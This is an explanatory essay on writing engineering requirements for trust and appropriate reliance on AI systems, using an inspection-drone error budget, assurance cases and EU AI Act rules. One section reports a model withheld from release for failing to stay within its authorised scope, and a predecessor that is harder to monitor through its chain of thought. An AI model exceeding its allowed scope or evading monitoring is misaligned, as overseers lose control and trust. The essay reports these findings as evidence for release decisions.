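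*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that measured trust, reliance and accuracy together. The 192 participants were given eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays: a single score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or words coloured a darker red when the model was less certain of them. Participants could follow links or search the web before they decided.

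| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% | 3.58 |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% | 3.50 |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Coloured words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 3.62 |

Neither final accuracy nor confidence in the AI's answers differed significantly among the groups. People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI significantly more often than people who saw no display. But they accepted about 6 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

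The colouring may also have reflected uncertainty about wording rather than the chance of a mistake. For example, a model can give "thin" and "narrow" similar probabilities while giving a high probability to there being a crack. A reader could also take the many uncoloured words as confirmation that the rest of the answer is true.

People who saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web on 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent for people who saw no display. They also clicked fewer links and said they relied on the AI more, although they did not agree with it more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer without outside help. Using the scores instead of checking elsewhere is risky because the same model produced both the answer and the scores, so an error in interpreting the question could make both wrong.

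The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences. The single score and the step scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the word colours came from its internal probabilities. The displays also looked very different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that real products would also use different methods for each level of detail, but the results still apply only to these particular displays.

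Several things could explain why accuracy did not improve. The researchers deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. They also chose questions that popular search engines could not readily answer, so people who doubted the AI had no easy way to find the right answer. The researchers could also have missed small improvements, because they planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects.

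Accuracy did improve in the experiment with "I'm not sure, but", on which Villavicencio and colleagues modelled much of their method. Plain words may work better than scores or colours for some users, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to be certain. *Highlight All the Phrases (2025)* reports that people preferred and trusted answers in which colours showed how factual each phrase was, but preference is not a reliable guide to how well a display works, because people can like a display that leads them to accept more wrong answers.

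## Setting engineering requirements for trust

A company ordering a bridge-inspection drone might write "users shall trust the system" into the contract and set the passing score at an average of 5.5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire. The manufacturer could meet that requirement without making the drone any better at finding cracks. It could give the drone a confident voice, hide the warnings about shade, or hire a famous engineer to praise it in the training video. Longer explanations might also work, as they did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

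The requirement also penalises manufacturers for disclosing a drone's limitations. Suppose the manufacturer adds an accurate display of how often the drone misses cracks in shaded joints, and the average trust score falls from 5.6 to 5.2. The drone is now safer to use but no longer meets the contract. If the company wants people to trust the drone only when it is trustworthy, the contract should specify the qualities that would make it trustworthy.

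### Whether designers can build trust in

Tate thinks that no important kind of trust comes from design and testing alone. People in industry often talk of "building in" trust, which Tate considers a mistake. Tate quotes a GE Digital executive, for example, who wrote that the potential of autonomous systems counts for nothing "unless you have built-in trust".

An autonomous system needs the trust of several groups who want different things. A military commander needs assurance before deploying the system, while its operator needs to know when to rely on it. Congress wants a justification for the funding, and the public wants to believe that the system serves national security within ethical limits. A table of failure rates might satisfy the commander without helping the operator decide when to rely on the system.

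Tate also argues that transparency does not automatically produce trust. A regulator and a passenger have different questions, knowledge and fears, so an explanation that helps one may not help the other. The metaphor of a clear window is misleading here because it implies that everyone who looks through it will see the same thing.

Designers also cannot predict how people will respond to a machine. A watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch and check it in the workshop, but designers often need trial and error with a machine's users to find out how they will come to trust it appropriately.

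By contrast, Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, whom Tate quotes, argue in their "Trust V" approach to engineering that trust, like quality, must be built into a system and not "bolted on" later. Work on trust should begin with the first plan for how people will use the system and continue throughout its life, with customers, users and contractors negotiating the methods. Tate replies that they are really describing how to make a system trustworthy, and that "negotiated" leaves out how much experimenting is involved.

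Much of this disagreement is about words. Tate himself says designers have to plan how people and the machine will work together from the start, because later changes to training or the interface generally cannot repair a bad plan. Design therefore affects reliance, and designers can set targets for appropriate reliance as well as trustworthiness. Tate's argument does show that only a test with real supervisors can confirm that a design meets the reliance target.

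### An error budget for the drone and its supervisor

An error budget divides the errors a project can tolerate among the parts that cause them. Suppose the drone labels 5 per cent of joints wrongly. The supervisor accepts 60 per cent of the wrong labels and corrects the rest. She also rejects 10 per cent of the right labels, looks at those joints again and reaches the wrong verdict on 20 per cent of them. The total error is

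E = e × a + (1 − e) × r × m

where e is the drone's error rate, a is the share of wrong labels she accepts, r is the share of right labels she rejects, and m is how often she then gets the joint wrong. This gives

E = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 3.0% + 1.9% = 4.9%

In 1,000 joints, she misses 30 of the drone's 50 mistakes and adds 19 of her own, for a total of 49 errors. Accepting every label would have left 50, so her review reduces the total by only one.

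| Change | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels wrongly overruled | Total error | Error if she accepts every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00% | 1.90% | 4.90% | 5.0% |
| Drone's errors halved | 1.50% | 1.95% | 3.45% | 2.5% |
| Acceptance of wrong labels halved | 1.50% | 1.90% | 3.40% | 5.0% |
| Rejection of right labels halved | 3.00% | 0.95% | 3.95% | 5.0% |
| Drone's errors and acceptance of wrong labels both halved | 0.75% | 1.95% | 2.70% | 2.5% |

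Halving the drone's errors and halving the supervisor's acceptance of wrong labels have nearly the same effect. If a better camera costs £500,000 and a better display £50,000, the company should probably try the display first.

The last column contains a less welcome result. When the drone's error rate falls to 2.5 per cent and the supervisor's habits stay the same, her review makes the results worse. There are fewer mistakes for her to catch, but slightly more right labels for her to overrule. Review reduces the number of errors only when

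e × (1 − a) > (1 − e) × r × m

that is, when she corrects more errors than she adds. It may still be worth having if she mostly catches missed cracks and mostly adds false alarms, since the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm.

The table changes one or two numbers and holds the others fixed, but in practice the others may change too. A frightening warning might halve the supervisor's acceptance of wrong labels but also make her reject more right ones. If she rejects more than about 18 per cent of the right labels, the total error is higher than before the warning. A better drone may also make her less watchful. If her acceptance of wrong labels rises to 80 per cent as the drone's errors halve, the total error is 3.95 per cent instead of 3.45.

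The budget also rests on the optimistic assumption that she corrects every wrong label she rejects. If she gets 20 per cent of those joints wrong too, the original total rises to 5.3 per cent, and she would do better to accept every label.

### Two requirements that a test can fail

Suppose the agency responsible for the bridges allows a total error of up to 3.5 per cent. The company keeps its drone, improves the display and aims for the 3.4 per cent in the table. It can now replace "users shall trust the system" with one requirement for the drone and another for its users.

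| | Trustworthiness | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The drone mislabels at most 5% of joints | Supervisors accept at most 30% of wrong labels and reject at most 10% of right ones |
| Context | Concrete bridges in daylight and light wind | Ordinary shifts, with the usual workload |
| Population | All joints on the bridges under contract | Trained supervisors with at least three months' experience of the drone |
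| Confidence level | 95% | 95% for each limit |
| A result that passes | 38 wrong labels in 1,000 | 22 of 100 wrong labels accepted, and 84 of 1,000 right labels rejected |

The passing results are stricter than the limits because a system that doesn't meet a limit can still score well in a test by chance. A drone that mislabels 5 per cent of joints has less than a 5 per cent chance of making 38 or fewer mistakes in 1,000, if its mistakes are independent.

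Testing the reliance requirement takes enough people as well as enough labels. If five supervisors see 20 wrong labels each, the company learns a lot about those five but little about the other 200. Their experience also matters, because a supervisor may check labels far more carefully in her first week than after three months without a serious mistake.

Wrong labels are also rare. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the company needs about 2,000 joints to get 100 wrong labels. It could plant more, but supervisors will soon become suspicious if one in every four labels is wrong. Planting a few over several months of ordinary work would distort their behaviour less, as long as someone corrects each planted label before it affects a real bridge. The company could also use these records to check the budget's assumption that a second look goes wrong at most 20 per cent of the time.

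Neither requirement contains a trust score. If supervisors fail the reliance test, though, a questionnaire can help show whether they overestimate the drone or don't have time to check it.

### Assurance cases

An authority cannot decide whether to permit a system from test results alone. Tate suggests stating which claim each group of stakeholders needs to believe, which argument supports it, and how much confidence the evidence must provide. The purpose of testing is then to supply the evidence that each argument lacks. An assurance case sets this out in writing. A very small one for the drone might look like this.

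| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On concrete bridges in daylight, trained supervisors using the drone get at most 3.5% of joints wrong |
| Argument | Errors come from wrong labels that supervisors accept and right labels that they wrongly overrule. Tests show that both are rare enough, and the tests resemble ordinary work |
| Evidence | The drone mislabelled 36 of 1,000 joints. Supervisors accepted 20 of 100 wrong labels and rejected 80 of 1,000 right ones, getting 9 of those 80 joints wrong |
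| Counter-argument | The supervisors knew they were taking part in a test, so they checked more carefully than they do at work |

The counter-argument is that the test results, even if correct, may not apply to ordinary work. This objection is serious because a similar laboratory effect may explain why the medical-imaging software in Tate's paper did better in experiments than in clinics. Repeating the test with more supervisors would not answer the objection.

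The company could instead send climbers to 800 joints that supervisors have already dealt with in ordinary work. Suppose the climbers find that the drone mislabelled 40 of them and that supervisors accepted 22 of those labels, or 55 per cent (95 per cent interval about 38 to 71 per cent). This acceptance rate is well above the limit of 30 per cent, and using it in the original budget gives a total error of 4.65 per cent. The claim fails, although the measurements in the first test were sound. If supervisors had accepted only 9 of the 40, the counter-argument would have been much weaker.

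Tate's paper concentrates on arguments in a system's favour. The company that writes an assurance case usually wants approval, so it has little reason to look for arguments against the system. An authority can ask the company to list the strongest counter-arguments and let an independent reviewer add others, though they may still miss an important one.

Each approval decision needs its own supporting case. Before approving a test flight over an empty field, the authority needs evidence that the drone will stay over the field, but not that it can find cracks. Tate similarly distinguishes releasing a system to a test range from certifying it for use.

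He also argues that a single set of cases should cover attributes that engineers have traditionally left to separate specialists. That separation works for a toaster, because its safety has little to do with how well it browns bread. But in a self-driving car, safety, security, reliability and performance all affect one another. Similarly, a security update that slows a drone's image processing could make the drone miss more cracks.

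### What resists specification

Requirements for the drone's label are easy to write because a joint is either cracked or sound. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes harder cases from a workshop of UK researchers. It defines a specification as a definitive description of a system that engineers can use to build or check the system.

Rules written for people are often too vague to serve as engineering requirements. Under the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Learner drivers learn what that means over many hours of practice, but a car's software needs a rule it can calculate. A gap that is polite on an empty road may be impossible in heavy traffic. Another rule forbids pulling out in a way that makes another driver slow down, so whether the car complies depends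 partly on what the other driver does.

Specifications also leave out facts that people take for granted. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. An automatic tool that tries to generate software from this requirement may report that the task is impossible, because the requirement doesn't rule out a wall moving and hitting the robot. Adding the assumption that walls stay still solves the problem, but the software is then not guaranteed to avoid collisions in a warehouse with sliding partitions.

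#### Changing behaviour

Most methods for setting requirements assume that engineers can state them completely before anyone uses the system. This is a poor fit for a machine that keeps learning, and it can be a poor fit for one whose user changes. One of the paper's examples is a powered mobility aid for disabled children, who need different kinds and amounts of help as their skills develop. A limit on how often the aid takes over the steering could be right for a child at first but hold them back a year later.

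Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore want certification to continue while a system is in use. For example, a drone that learns from its supervisors' corrections could be tested on a new sample of joints every month and returned to its last approved version if it failed. Repeated testing would cost more than a single test, but the result of a single test goes out of date as the system learns.

A specification may also have to change because people's trust has changed, even if the system is safe. For example, residents might lose confidence in a drone that flies close to their windows. The company could require it to stay farther away, but its photographs would then be less sharp.

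#### Conflicting attributes and conflicting interests

Some requirements cannot all be met at once. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that can contradict each other. Suppose a lender's software approves 80 per cent of applicants who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, in both of two districts. In the first district, 50 of 100 applicants would repay, so the software approves 40 of them and 10 of the others. In the second, only 20 of 100 would repay, so it approves 16 of them and 16 of the others. The software meets a definition of fairness that requires these approval rates to be equal across districts, but not one that requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay, because 80 per cent of those approved in the first district would repay and only 50 per cent in the second.

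People who would repay have the same chance of approval in both districts, so the software is fair by one definition. It is unfair by another, because 80 per cent of approved applicants repay in the first district and only 50 per cent in the second. Better data might reduce this conflict, but only much better predictions or more similar districts would remove it, so someone has to choose which definition goes into the requirement.

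The drone requires the same kind of choice. If engineers lower its threshold for reporting a crack, it might miss 5 cracks in 100 instead of 20, but raise 60 false alarms on every 1,000 sound joints instead of 10. People who drive over the bridge will prefer the lower threshold, while the climbers who investigate false alarms may prefer the higher one. Tate notes that regulators may tolerate less risk of injury than insurers or manufacturers. Tests can show these groups what each threshold would do, but the requirement should also record who chose the threshold and why, so that someone can reopen the decision if circumstances change.

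### Staying within scope as a condition of release

A developer can make an attribute a condition of release, so that a bad result stops a product however well it does in other respects. OpenAI seems to have done this in September 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

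A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had announced that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That finding required stronger safeguards during development and before release, whereas OpenAI withheld the later model from the public because it failed to respect limits. This distinction makes sense because safeguards can restrict who uses a dangerous ability, but they are harder to design for a model that may not respect restrictions.

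The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that whether a model stays within scope can decide its release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had set a pass mark in advance, because a company could also reach such a decision by using its judgement about worrying results. A requirement that outsiders could check would name the test, the permitted rate of breaches and the confidence level. The choice of test matters because OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders.

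Improving one attribute can also make another worse. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that keeps to its scope better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If testers rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model stayed within scope by intention or by luck, the assurance case for a model that is harder to monitor needs stronger evidence from the model's actions.

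### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains legal requirements for both sides of the error budget, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule on human oversight. A provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

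- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- intervene, or stop it safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration and border authorities may be exempt.

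Article 14 of the AI Act is much better than a demand for trust, which could be met by persuasion without giving a supervisor the means to override a drone. But it sets no limit on how many wrong outputs people may accept. A supervisor can understand automation bias and still accept 60 per cent of wrong labels because she has 400 labels to review in a morning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. In this example the cause is the workload, which is controlled by her employer rather than the drone's manufacturer.

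For trustworthiness, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but gives no figures. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this, so a supervisor should at least be able to look both up. They must also protect the system against attacks and, if it keeps learning, reduce the risk that it will learn from its own biased outputs. A drone could do this if it assumed that every label its supervisor accepted was correct.

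These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some biometric systems, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They will apply to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when a change would make it safer.

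These requirements will also apply to many autonomous machines through other laws. The same regulation moved machinery, which can include factory robots, out of the part of the Act that applies in full. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also take the Act's requirements into account when it makes civil aviation rules. An engineer who reads only the AI Act could therefore miss the rules that will apply to a particular machine.

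The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists characteristics for organisations to consider, such as reliability, safety, security and fairness, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. An error budget would fit well under "measure", but the bridge company would still have to decide whether 3.5 per cent is low enough.

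Discussions of military testing have often combined assurance with operator trust. Tate quotes a 2020 paper by Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz, who wrote that the ultimate goal of testing should be to build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who uses it. Tate objects that these needs differ, and that the operator's trust also depends on training, familiarity and the interface. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in 2023, is closer to Tate's approach on this point. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers can check for these features without setting a required level of trust.

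### When nobody knows the right answer

Every number in the error budget depends on knowing which labels are wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions where nobody knows which labels are wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was trustworthy about distance and the hiker relied on it, but we can't conclude from this whether the hiker decided well. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking someone more experienced might all have been better than choosing a path.

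According to Benk and Sokol, calibration assumes three things that can fail in such cases:

1. Someone can tell whether the system's output is correct.
2. The standard for judging it stays the same, although advice can change what a person wants.
3. The goals and options are already settled, so the only remaining question is whether to trust the advice.

Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the possible situations and consequences, and can know or find out the probabilities. In a large world, they cannot make a complete list. Trusting an AI is then only one way to deal with uncertainty, alongside following a rule, taking a small step or waiting. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people work out their goals and options and choose among these strategies.

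This objection barely applies to the drone's labels, because a climber can check whether a joint is cracked, and the answer doesn't depend on the supervisor's goals. The objection is much stronger if the drone's software also recommends whether to close the bridge. Closing it might prevent a collapse, but it might also delay ambulances and cut off a village for the winter. If engineers, residents and doctors disagree about which recommendations were wrong, the agency cannot calculate what share of wrong recommendations its staff accept, so the error budget doesn't apply.

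The hiking example counts only partly against calibration. The tool gave reliable advice about distance and none about shelter. In Lee and See's terms, a hiker whose trust had high functional specificity would trust the tool about distance but not about shelter. The accident is therefore partly a familiar kind of over-trust, in which someone relies on a good answer to the wrong question. But calibration would not have prompted the hiker to think of shelter. Benk and Sokol have a point here, and better measurement of trust cannot answer it.

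They also consider the reply that researchers only need a more exact theory of reliance, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. They answer that its benchmark, a rational decision-maker, works only after someone has settled the problem. They are right about the benchmark, but many large decisions contain small questions with checkable answers. The agency can test whether the software measures cracks correctly and forecasts traffic well, even if it cannot test whether "close the bridge" is correct. It should not present good results on those parts as evidence that the final recommendation is good.

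Testers can check some requirements without knowing what the right decision is. For example, an agency can require the software never to close a bridge without a person's approval, to list the goals it considered, and to state which ones it left out. The agency could also give the software to a randomly chosen half of its districts and compare accidents, delays and repair costs over several years. This might show whether the software helps overall, although people would still have to decide how to weigh an accident against a delay.

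Benk and Sokol's own proposal is harder to turn into requirements. They would judge a decision by whether its structure represented the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable strategy, which they admit is difficult. Most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success, however sound the reasoning. Benk and Sokol object to researchers using calibration beyond its proper scope without checking its assumptions, but they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. An engineer can check those assumptions when writing a reliance requirement by naming who will decide which outputs were wrong and how they will find out.
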